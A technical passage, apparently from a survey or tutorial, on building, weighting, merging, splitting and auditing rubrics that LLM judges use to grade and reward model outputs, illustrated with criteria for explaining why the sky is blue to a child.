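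A later test did not reproduce the advantage of correlation-aware weights over weights chosen by a model. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only the method of combining the verdicts. Compared with importance scores from a model, correlation-aware weights lowered accuracy from 73.20% to 72.20% with one judge and raised it from 73.00% to 73.27% with another. Combining the scores through a hierarchy of related criteria lowered accuracy by 0.60 and 1.67 points. The paper did not test equal weights, the baseline over which Shen and colleagues had found the larger gains.

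The formula reduces the weights of correlated criteria whatever the cause of the correlation, so Simple Words and Engagingness would lose weight if good writers tended to manage both. It gives more weight to a criterion whose scores vary little, even if they vary little because nearly every text passes. The developer needs more graded texts than criteria, because the matrix estimated from, for example, eight texts and 20 criteria has no inverse.

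Yang and colleagues base the weights on importance instead. A model compares every pair of criteria twice, once in each order, and decides which matters more for the request. A program then looks for weights whose ratios fit these answers, using a method that Thomas Saaty developed for decision analysis in 1977. Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy on six benchmarks than with equal weights or competing methods, including Shen and colleagues' formula.

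However, this method doesn't necessarily correct double counting. If two criteria overlap, the model can call it a tie, which doesn't reduce their weight. Suppose Accuracy beats the other three criteria, those three tie, and a winning criterion gets twice the weight of the one it beats. Accuracy then receives 40% and the others 20% each. Text A wins by 6.6 to 6.2 because Accuracy counts for more, but the two language criteria together still have twice the weight of Engagingness.

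### The case against merging

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that it can be better to keep overlapping criteria as they are. They prompt a model to write criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They pool the lists and remove a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one.

They give two reasons for going no further. First, a model that merges criteria has to judge which ones are redundant, and any bias in those judgments carries over into the rubric. Second, if several roles independently produce much the same criterion, it may be especially important, and merging the duplicates would reduce its influence.

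To test this, they had a model consolidate the pooled criteria. Accuracy fell on both benchmarks with every judge. The results for three of the judges were:

| Judge | RewardBench-2, not merged | RewardBench-2, merged | JudgeBench, not merged | JudgeBench, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.2% | 46.2% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 52.7% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 57.1% |

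These losses are large, but the prompt did more than merge duplicates. It also required the model to delete both criteria whenever two contradicted each other, and to return no more than 20. Five roles usually produce 15 to 35 criteria in total, so the limit alone could have removed useful ones. The prompt also gave each merged criterion only the highest weight among its duplicates, which discards the signal that Fu and colleagues consider valuable.

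A developer can preserve that signal by adding the weights. If the merged language criterion has a weight of 2, Text A scores 6.0 and Text B 6.5, as before the merge. The developer can then see that language makes up half of the total and decide whether it should. Fu and colleagues did not test summed weights, so their experiment can't show whether merging itself made the results worse.

Agreement between the roles also probably does not reflect independent opinions, because the same model plays all five. If the model tends to include clarity as a criterion, it may do so in every role. In a comparison using Qwen2.5-3B, generating criteria five times without roles raised accuracy on RewardBench-2 from 40.3% to 43.9%, while using the five roles raised it to 51.2%. On JudgeBench, the figures were 40.9%, 45.1% and 55.1%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the roles' different points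 of view, which may contribute criteria that a single evaluator would miss.

Repetition sometimes gives a sensible result. One question in the paper asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. Two of its nine criteria give points for acknowledging that this is impractical, and together they carry 6 of the 25 points. That may well be the most important thing for an answer to do, but a single criterion worth 6 points would express this more clearly, and its weight would not depend on how many roles mentioned it.

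Merging two similar criteria and summing their weights can make a score more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. When the criteria are separate, the judge assesses the quality twice, so a mistake on one may matter less. After a merge, one wrong verdict affects the whole combined weight. Grading the merged criterion several times could partly offset this, although a judge may well repeat the same mistake.

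### What a merge can lose

If a merged criterion leaves out a requirement, changing its weight cannot restore it. PReMISE's rewriting prompt tells the model to describe the common quality without the specifics, which can remove a useful detail. For example, "compares light to something the child has touched" and "compares light to something the child has seen" could become "uses a comparison". A comparison with radio waves, which the child has neither touched nor seen, would then pass. RubricHub's prompt protects such details by forbidding the model to merge criteria with different thresholds or methods.

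Joining the descriptions of two criteria with "and" keeps the details of both, but the merged criterion is no longer atomic. If a developer combines Simple Words with Friendly Tone and an output scores 4, they can't tell from that score whether the next version of the prompt should ask for easier words or a kinder tone, as they could from separate scores.

Before deleting the original criteria, the developer can use the merged criterion to regrade the texts on which the originals' scores differed most. For example, "You are too little to understand light" might score 9 on Simple Words and 2 on Child-Friendly Language. If it scores 9 on the merged criterion, the new description has lost the requirement about tone. PReMISE records which candidates went into each merged criterion, so the developer can trace such a loss even after several rounds.

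## Splitting broad criteria

A criterion is too broad if a text can meet one part of it and fail another. Engagingness is too broad, for example, because an explanation of the blue sky for a child might compare light to something familiar, like a bouncy ball, but give the child nothing to do. Another might ask the child to guess the answer but never mention anything familiar.

The easiest sign that a criterion is too broad is the word "and". In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen and colleagues tell the model writing their criteria that it can split most criteria containing "and". The description of Engagingness contains no "and", so the developer would have to notice from the grading that it is too broad, for instance when the judge praises a joke in one text and a question in the next.

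A criterion may also be too broad if nearly every text passes it. For example, 19 out of 20 texts could pass "The explanation helps the child understand the sky" despite large differences between them. But a high pass rate can also mean that the texts are good. Nearly every text might pass a criterion against telling the child to look at the sun, but that criterion covers only one thing, so it can't be split.

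The developer could replace Engagingness with two yes-or-no criteria:

- Familiar Comparison: the explanation compares the science to something a five-year-old has seen or done.
- Invitation: the explanation gives the child something to guess, imagine or try that bears on the science.

This split changes the standard as well as the number of criteria. If either a comparison or an invitation used to be enough, a text with only one of them now gets half credit instead of full credit. Jokes and stories also stop counting unless they contain a comparison or an invitation. Splitting an "or" turns alternatives into separate requirements, so a developer who is happy with either should keep one criterion.

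### The arithmetic of a split

A single yes-or-no test that requires both parts gives nothing for half a success:

| Explanation contains | One joint test | Two tests, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison and an invitation | 1 | 1 |
| A comparison only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The two tests also show the developer what to fix. Rao and Callison-Burch used pass rates on separate criteria to guide revisions of a peer-review agent, and its score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. But medical advice that names the right drug and a dangerous dose should probably get no credit, rather than half, so a joint test works better there.

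Splitting also changes the weights. Suppose the developer has merged the two language criteria, leaving Accuracy, Language and Engagingness with equal weights. Splitting Engagingness in two raises its share of the total from a third to a half. In general, if one of n equal criteria becomes k criteria with the same weight as the others, its share becomes

k / (n − 1 + k)

If engagement were split into five parts instead of two, it would make up 5/7 of the total, or 71%. As with duplicate criteria, the extra weight can change which text wins. Dividing the original weight among the parts keeps engagement's share at a third.

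More criteria also mean more chances for the judge to be wrong. If a judge gets each verdict right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that five verdicts are all right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To get all five right 90% of the time, the judge would need to be about 98% accurate on each. *RecurSE* (2026), a paper on judges that evaluate their own verdicts, reports both accuracy per criterion and an "all-correct rate", the share of texts on which every verdict is right.

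How much this matters depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. If the score is an average of five verdicts, one wrong verdict moves it by a fifth of the scale, whereas a wrong verdict on a single joint test moves it by the whole scale. If a text must pass every criterion, one wrong "no" fails it. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, calculate that if ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of good texts, only about 60% of good texts would pass all ten.

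They also measured the effect on RAGTruth, a set of document-based answers that people had checked for invented content. With no criteria, the judge passed 80.6% of the faithful answers. With ten general criteria that all had to be met, it passed 41.2%, while the share of unfaithful answers it caught rose only from 88.1% to 95.0%. When they put the same ten requirements into one paragraph and asked for a single verdict, the judge passed 75.0% of the faithful answers. Most of the loss therefore came from the rule for combining verdicts. In another test, on computer security reports, allowing one failed criterion raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

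Adding criteria doesn't necessarily make more correct reports fail, even under the strict rule. In the same security task, increasing a hand-written list from two criteria to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 100%, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. Those criteria required only what a correct report contained.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

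Shen and colleagues automated splitting in a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition. For each request, it works as follows.

1. A model reads the request and eight sample responses, four from each of two models, and writes a first list of yes-or-no criteria.
2. A judge checks every criterion against the eight responses. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the method treats it as too broad.
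3. The model replaces the broad criterion with exactly two narrower ones. Its prompt contains the whole list, so that it can avoid overlap.
4. One filter rejects a new criterion if it favours the output of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over that of a stronger one, GPT-4o. Another rejects it if it overlaps substantially with an existing criterion, and a further check looks for contradictions.
5. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

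On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round. Checking 20 criteria against eight samples takes 160 verdicts before the judge grades any new text.

The table shows how often judges chose the better of two responses on JudgeBench and PPE, the two collections of response pairs from the weighting experiment.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
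|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after reading sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Split and filtered, correlation-aware weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The largest gain over using no criteria is 17.7 percentage points, for GPT-4o on JudgeBench. Splitting accounts for a small part of this at most. Writing criteria after reading sample responses added 11.2 points, the cycle of splitting and filtering added 3.2, and the weights added 3.3. In the other three columns, the cycle added between 2.3 and 6.5 points. Shen and colleagues did not report a version that split criteria without filtering them, so their results don't separate the two effects.

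The choice of sample responses mattered more than the splitting. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 70.0% when the samples came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.6% with Gemini alone and 57.4% with GPT-4o alone. With GPT-4o and a small Llama model it was 54.3%, slightly worse than with no criteria. Shen and colleagues suggest that strong samples reveal when a criterion is too coarse. If half the samples are poor, they may fail a broad criterion and so keep it from being split.

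The stopping rule made less difference. Stopping after 5, 10, 15 or 20 rejections gave 68.6%, 67.4%, 70.0% and 66.3% respectively, with no steady trend across the 350 pairs. The researchers used 15, the best of the four values, for their main results, which may slightly inflate the JudgeBench figures.

### What the splitting rule gets wrong

The rule for choosing what to split can't distinguish a broad criterion from a simple requirement that good responses meet. One of the paper's examples is a trick question about how many apples are left if there are 10 today and someone ate one yesterday. The first six criteria cover the correct answer, 10, and the reasoning behind it, but the method then added two that reward imaginative storytelling. A correct, plain answer loses both points. Strong models probably gave the same answer, so their responses differed in little except decoration.

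Splitting can also lose a requirement. For a question about the influence of Greek thought on science, the first list included a criterion against crediting the Greeks with modern ideas such as peer review. The final list of 26 criteria omits this warning, and one criterion rewards a response for identifying how Greek dialectic shaped peer review.

Shen and colleagues knew that repeated splitting could produce criteria that reflect quirks of the sample responses, and they relied on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to prevent this. Neither would catch the storytelling criteria, which were new and didn't contradict anything on the list.

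### Training with split criteria

Shen and colleagues also used the criteria as rewards to train two small models on 4,000 real chat requests. The reward rose by about 150% to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 55% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages are hard to compare, because each method measured progress with its own criteria, and a model that fails many narrow criteria at the start has more room to improve. Scores on separate benchmarks, such as HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, are better evidence.

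| Criteria used in training | Qwen, BiGGen-Bench | Qwen, HealthBench-Hard | Llama, BiGGen-Bench | Llama, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Not split, written after reading samples | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 81.3 | 60.1 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| Split and filtered, correlation-aware weights | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

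With equal weights, splitting added 2.1 points and filtering added 1.7 on BiGGen-Bench, but they added only 0.8 and 0.4 on the medical questions. Most of the medical improvement came from training on criteria of any kind.

### Two later checks

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the method on RubricBench, whose response pairs are chosen to mislead judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the split criteria scored 57.6%, compared with 59.0% for criteria the judge wrote itself and 83.1% for human criteria. The split criteria did better than the judge's own on ordinary chat (65.3% against 54.7%) but worse on science and mathematics (56.8% against 64.4%). Sun and colleagues point out that criteria drawn from sample responses miss whatever those responses leave out. They were testing the method as a rival to their own, so they had less reason to tune it.

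Qian and colleagues tested whether splitting finds requirements that a plain list misses. One model wrote criteria either as a flat list or by dividing broad qualities into narrower ones, and two judges compared the results with expert criteria. Splitting covered 57.4% of the expert criteria according to one judge and 43.9% according to the other. The researchers also generated as many flat lists as splitting had needed model calls, and these covered 56.8% and 41.1% on average. The gains are small, and the comparison may favour splitting because the researchers averaged the flat lists' coverage instead of measuring what the lists covered together.

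### How splitting can hide what is missing

Suppose a full explanation of why the sky is blue has to make three points: sunlight is a mix of colours, air scatters the blue part most, and so blue light reaches our eyes from all over the sky. If an explanation says only "Sunlight is a mix of colours", a judge that splits the text into claims and checks each one will confirm that this claim is true but miss the absence of the other two points.

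Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured this effect. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang compared four prompts:

- Split the candidate: list its claims and check each against the reference.
- Holistic: read the whole candidate with a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and don't list claims.
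- Split the reference: list its claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Split both.

There were 200 questions from each of three collections. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the faulty candidates contained only half of the reference's answers. In TruthfulQA, they were wrong answers, typically popular misconceptions. These are the results for one of the judges, GPT-4.1:

| Prompt | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
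|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 56.5% | 92.75% | 97.75% |
| Holistic | 72.0% | 99.75% | 96.75% |
| Split the reference | 93.25% | 99.5% | 97.25% |
| Split both | 80.25% | 98.75% | 98.0% |

Across four judges, the holistic prompt beat splitting the candidate by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points on ASQA and by 1.75 to 7.0 on QAMPARI. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate was ahead by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and for two of the judges the lead was larger than chance would explain. Checking claims one by one will expose a misconception, because it contradicts the reference, but an omission leaves no claim to check. Adding the word "completeness" to the splitting prompt did not close the gap in a smaller test on ASQA.

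Chen and colleagues cite Zhang's work as a reason to think that decomposition isn't always better, but Zhang split answers, not criteria. The closest equivalent to splitting a criterion is splitting the reference, which turns "the answer is complete" into one test for each required point. On ASQA, the prompt that split the reference beat the holistic one by 12.5 to 21.25 points with all three judges that used it. GPT-4.1 recognised 87% of the incomplete answers when it split the reference and 16% when it split the candidate.

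This advantage depends on how strictly the developer defines completeness. Zhang relabelled 60 of the candidates by hand and accepted some that were correct but not exhaustive. The order reversed against these labels, with splitting the candidate slightly ahead of the holistic prompt and splitting the reference last. Each prompt beat the next by only one or two candidates, and one person supplied all the labels. Still, a developer who wants a short, true answer for a five-year-old may not want to penalise every missing point.

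When a broad criterion is split, the narrower criteria can miss faults that the broad one would have caught. An explanation for a child could use a bouncy ball as a comparison and include a guessing game, but still lose the child's attention because it is 400 words long. It would pass Familiar Comparison and Invitation, though a judge could have marked it down under the old Engagingness criterion. One precaution is to keep scoring the broad criterion with a weight of zero, and to read any text that scores badly on it but well on the narrower ones.

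### Complexity and the way parts are combined

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh and colleagues compared holistic grading with analytic grading, which scores each criterion separately, on school essays and responses to written instructions. They measured how well two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with human graders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when judge and humans rank the texts in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. For analytic grading, they either put all the criteria in one request or sent a separate request for each.

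For essays on the first of three topics, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.437. When it graded five criteria in one request, four of them did slightly better, at 0.439 to 0.464. For the other two topics, the overall scores reached 0.695 and 0.629, and most of the separate criteria did worse. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helped with the first topic because its holistic rubric was the most complex and required many decisions for a single score. Llama's results don't fit this explanation, since its overall score did better than all five criteria even on the first topic (0.576 against 0.559 at most). The human scores also differed between the two conditions, so a low tau for one criterion may partly reflect how hard people found it to grade.

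Splitting did worse on the written instructions, where experts had given 250 responses both an overall score and yes-or-no answers on each requirement:

| What the judge graded | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Each requirement in its own request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| All requirements in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Huynh and colleagues think the rule for combining the answers may be the cause, because a plain share of "yes" answers ignores how much each requirement matters. That can't explain the large difference between the last two rows, which use the same requirements. When the judges answered everything in one request, they strongly favoured "yes".

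When the researchers compared separate scores with overall scores for essays, they used a stricter rule. One essay beat another only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose one explanation scores 9 for Familiar Comparison and 3 for Invitation, and another scores 4 for both. The first has the higher average, 6 to 4, but neither wins under the strict rule. The more parts a developer splits a criterion into, the more often neither text will win.

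Other changes to the rubric also affected agreement. Adding context and three graded essays to the separate requests raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 essay criteria, while Llama's rose on five and fell on seven. Cutting the holistic rubric's many examples to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on the first topic but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. Unlike the examples for the third topic, those for the first had come with explanations, which may be why losing them mattered more.

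### When to split and when to keep the whole

Splitting should work best when a requirement consists of separate points that a judge can check one at a time, such as facts an answer must contain. Faults confined to one place are also easier to find when the judge checks the text in parts. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges detected research agents' errors more accurately when they examined single steps or passages than when they judged the whole work, although this splits the text rather than the criteria.

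Separate yes-or-no verdicts can also make different judges agree more closely on a ranking. Malaquias Junior and colleagues found that their three judges agreed on as few as 7 of 16 ranks when giving overall scores and on at least 14 when applying separate criteria, before any filtering. The average gap between neighbouring models was almost the same (2.24 points with overall scores and 2.22 with criteria), and the study didn't compare either ranking with human judgments.

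A weak judge may need narrower criteria than a strong one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to write criteria for judges of different sizes. It had to write more precise criteria for the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters. Training with these criteria produced better models than training with the vaguer criteria that were enough for judges of up to 32 billion parameters. The survey adds that narrow criteria help fully only if the judge can apply them reliably.

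A holistic verdict should work better when quality depends on how the parts fit together, or when a small fault in one part shouldn't make the whole text fail. In the RAGTruth experiment, answers that combined several passages fared worst under the ten criteria. One criterion ruled out any conclusion the source didn't directly support, and more than half of the faithful answers to questions failed it, though people had accepted the mild inferences in them.

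Grading two good texts separately may not show which is better. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for predicting which of two pieces of code people prefer, adapts Shen and colleagues' approach because the original grades each response separately. If two explanations both contain an invitation, both pass, even if one invites the child to shine a torch through milky water and the other's invitation is just "Imagine the sky!" The developer can ask the judge which explanation meets the criterion better, or go back to a graded scale.

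After a split, seeing the broad criterion still seems to help the judge. Qian and colleagues took correct responses and made small edits so that each edited version violated known criteria, then asked two judges to identify exactly which ones. Showing the broader qualities above each narrow criterion improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell in all six, by up to 7.5 points, when the judge checked the broad qualities first and looked at the narrow criteria only where it suspected a problem, because if it missed a problem in a broad quality, it never checked the criteria under it. For the children's explanations, the judge could see "Engagingness: holds a child's interest in why the sky is blue" above Invitation, which would give it another reason to fail "Can you guess what I had for lunch?"

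## Testing a revised set of criteria

Suppose the developer has merged the two language criteria and reworded Engagingness. The new list may read better without producing better grades. The developer can spot some faults in the wording and weights before any grading. Others appear only when a judge grades the same explanations with the old and new sets and the developer compares the results with scores people gave.

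### Nine faults to look for in the text

Aich and colleagues compiled a list of rubric faults called the Rubric Failure Taxonomy, or RIFT. In four rounds, experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. A language model proposed categories from the first critiques, and the experts revised them until they found no new kinds of fault in further rubrics.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example for the children's explanations |
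|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Nothing explains what a word of judgment means | "The explanation is engaging." |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact without an answer or source | "The cause of the blue sky is correct." |
| Non-atomic criterion | One score covers several requirements | "The explanation is true, simple and friendly." |
| Missing criterion | The rubric doesn't test something the task requires | No criterion asks for a cause. |
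| Rigidity | The criterion allows only one of several good ways | "The explanation compares light to a bouncy ball." |
| Redundancy | Two criteria score the same thing | "Uses easy words" and "Avoids hard words" |
| Hackability | Padding is enough for full marks | "The explanation contains at least three comparisons." |
| Misalignment | The criterion tests the wrong goal | "The explanation cites two scientific papers." |
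| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points can outweigh essential ones | Length has a weight of 5 and Accuracy a weight of 1. |

RIFT classes the first three as faults of reliability, because they lead graders to give different scores, and the other six as faults of validity. Distinguishing the faults matters because they need different repairs. For example, "engaging" needs a definition, while "the cause is correct" is clear but needs the correct cause written next to it.

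To test whether the criteria can be gamed, the developer can try to write a bad explanation that earns full marks. For example, "Light is like a ball. Light is like a frog. Light is like soup" would satisfy a criterion that only asks for three comparisons, even though it explains nothing about light.

### The content validity ratio

To find out whether each criterion belongs in the rubric, Aich and colleagues use a measure that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each member of a panel decides whether the criterion is essential to the task. If nₑ of the N members say that it is, the content validity ratio is

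CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the criterion essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. Suppose the developer asks a physics teacher, a nursery teacher, a children's author and two parents about the original four criteria:

| Criterion | "Essential" votes | Calculation | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | (5 − 2.5) / 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Simple Words | 4 | (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 | 0.6 |
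| Engagingness | 3 | (3 − 2.5) / 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Child-Friendly Language | 2 | (2 − 2.5) / 2.5 | −0.2 |

The average is 0.4. If the developer deletes Child-Friendly Language, the average rises to 0.6, even if that criterion was the rubric's only check on a condescending tone. A vague criterion can also score 1 if everyone agrees that the quality it describes matters, because the ratio depends only on the votes.

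The same votes can also show whether a rubric's weights match the importance of its criteria. Aich and colleagues rank the criteria by weight and by CVR, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A negative correlation means that less essential criteria tend to carry more weight. Of the 60 expert-written rubrics in the study, 12 could not be ranked by CVR because all their criteria had the same value. Among the other 48, the average correlation was only 0.195, and 10 rubrics had a negative one. Those 10 are worth rechecking, but some may be sound, because five voters can produce only six different CVRs and a single vote could turn a weak positive correlation negative.

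A related calculation gives the share of the score that a text keeps after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the rest. With four equal weights, an explanation that fails Accuracy keeps 75%. If Accuracy has a weight of 3 and the others 1, it keeps 50%. Aich and colleagues report only the highest such figure for each rubric, which can mislead here. Tripling the weight of Accuracy raises that figure from 75% to 83%, because an explanation that fails only Simple Words now loses a smaller share of the score. The developer should therefore do the calculation separately for each essential criterion. The average of 95% for the 60 expert rubrics isn't alarming in itself, because any rubric with 20 equal criteria would have the same figure.

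Aich and colleagues simulated their panel of experts. GPT-5.5 read each task, invented five one-line profiles, such as a cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a report on emergency heart care, and voted in each role. The votes were therefore not independent. The researchers got similar results when they repeated part of the study with three other models, but this still only compared models with each other. Asking five real people about four criteria for the children's explanations would take a few minutes.

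### An experiment with planted faults

To test whether such measurements can identify a fault, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged good rubrics. They took 30 from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and 30 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line computing tasks. For each of eight faults, they damaged about half of the criteria in every rubric, which gave 480 faulty versions. They made another 240 from 15 of the rubrics by damaging about a quarter or three quarters of the criteria, for a total of 720. They tested the ninth fault, miscalibrated weighting, separately by moving weight away from the essential criteria.

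GPT-5.5 then helped produce 17 measurements of each version, including the average CVR, the number of criteria and the similarity of their wording. A simple statistical classifier learned which changes in these measurements accompanied each fault. On rubrics it had not seen during training, it identified the fault correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly to name the fault, was right 56.7% of the time.

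The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because its measurements compared each rubric with the undamaged version. Claude saw one version at a time and also had to recognise the 60 undamaged rubrics by answering "none", which it did for only 18% of them. It didn't identify the defect in any of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification. Some of the problems it reported in undamaged rubrics may have been real, since the originals weren't perfect. Still, a developer who asks a model what is wrong with a rubric should expect it to report a problem even if there isn't one.

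Some measurements also missed flaws in the criteria. Deleting criteria left the average CVR about the same because the remaining ones were still sound. Moving weight to inessential criteria affected only one of the 17 measurements, because the formulas for the other 16 don't use weights.

Merging criteria produced the most misleading result, because it raised average relevance while making the rubrics worse. Average relevance measures how well each criterion serves the task's goals, with important goals counting more. When the researchers joined pairs of different criteria with words such as "and", average relevance rose by 1.50 standard deviations, and it rose further as they merged more. The rubrics were worse because the merged criteria were no longer atomic. "The explanation is true, simple and friendly" serves three goals, so it looks more relevant than a criterion that serves one.

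A developer who has merged criteria therefore can't treat higher average relevance as evidence of improvement. Duplicating criteria also raised average relevance, by 0.31 standard deviations. Aich and colleagues recommend reporting the number of criteria next to any such average. They bundled separate requirements in their experiment, so it doesn't show that merging true duplicates is harmful.

### An audit of six rubric sources in use

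A rubric can pass every test of its text and still produce poor scores. Roy and colleagues used PReMISE to audit general criteria from six sources. Four earlier methods (Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ) derive criteria from ranked responses or similar comparisons, and AgentEval starts from a description of the task. The sixth source was PReMISE itself. The audit covered four properties:

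- Structure: three language models checked whether each criterion was atomic, free of contradictions, possible to judge from the material supplied, concrete and clear about its limits. The score is the average number of these five tests passed.
- Reliability: the main measure was Krippendorff's alpha between three judges.
- Fit with preferences: a judge using the criteria chose between two responses, and the researchers counted how often it picked the preferred one.
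- Resistance to undeserved high scores: for each criterion, a model wrote 500 responses meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose.

These are the results for each source before any repairs. Most are averages over four collections of ranked responses, but the effective dimensions are for only one of them, UltraFeedback.

| Source | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Undeserved high scores | Effective dimensions | Match with preferences |
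|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7% | 4 of 4 | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7% | 10 of 20 | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2% | 18 of 25 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9% | 7 of 9 | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0% | 3 of 4 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4% | 15 of 20 | 65.0% |

No source of criteria did best on every measure. CritiQ had the best structure, AgentEval the most agreement between judges, and AutoRule the most effective dimensions. Auto-Rubric had the fewest undeserved scores and matched preferences best, but the judges agreed least on its criteria. The edited versions of PReMISE's own set did not do best on every measure either. The version with the highest structure score, 4.45, matched preferences only 64.8% of the time.

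Good structure did not guarantee that criteria would match preferences well. AutoRule's criteria passed barely two of the five structural tests but matched preferences about as well as CritiQ's. Criteria that rarely apply are hard to exploit but measure very little, which limits the value of Auto-Rubric's resistance to undeserved scores. On UltraFeedback, its criteria applied to only 3% of requests on average, compared with 82% for AgentEval's.

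The effective dimensions come from a different formula than the 1.95 calculated for the developer's three criteria. Roy and colleagues divide each eigenvalue by the total to get its share pᵢ, then calculate

effective dimensions = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For eigenvalues of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1, this gives 2.16. The number should fall after a merge that removes a partly independent criterion, so a lower number doesn't necessarily mean the revised set is worse.

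The audit also tested judges without any criteria, and all six sources look worst in this comparison. One judge often failed to answer in the required format without criteria. In the other five combinations of judge and prompt, judges without criteria matched the preferences 68.7% of the time on average. The average was 65.1% with PReMISE's original set, 68.5% with the version selected to fit preferences, and 68.7% with Auto-Rubric. A new set can therefore beat the old one and still be no better than no criteria. The criteria tested were general ones for many kinds of request, so the result doesn't contradict the large gains from task-specific human criteria in RubricBench.

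### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

Judges can agree because they all make the same mistake. On SummEval, for instance, clarifying the criteria made judges agree more with one another but not measurably more with people.

In Roy and colleagues' results for HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations ranked by people, agreement between judges was almost the same for Inverse CAI (0.805) and AgentEval (0.811). It did not reflect the difference in the share of trick responses that earned undeserved high scores, which was 68.7% under Inverse CAI's criteria and 29.5% under AgentEval's.

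A preference collection can have the same problem if a model supplied the preferences. With one judge, DeepSeek-V3, PReMISE's selected criteria matched 82.7% of the preferences in UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4. On the three collections ranked by people, they matched 58.5% to 69.8%. UltraFeedback's pairs may be easier, but another model's preferences may also be easier for a judge to predict than people's.

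*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three judges with three human annotators on analyses of human rights cases. For comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the annotators. Each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the judges shared a pattern that differed from human judgment. The low agreement among annotators complicates that conclusion, because it makes their average score a poor standard that even a perfect judge could not match closely.

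Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula for effective votes, those ten judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored these correlations.

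Judges can also err in the same direction, and averaging their scores won't remove that error. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician about whether answers expressed enough uncertainty. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than a less strict clinician, so the size of the error depended partly on which person set the standard. A developer should therefore have more than one person grade each text.

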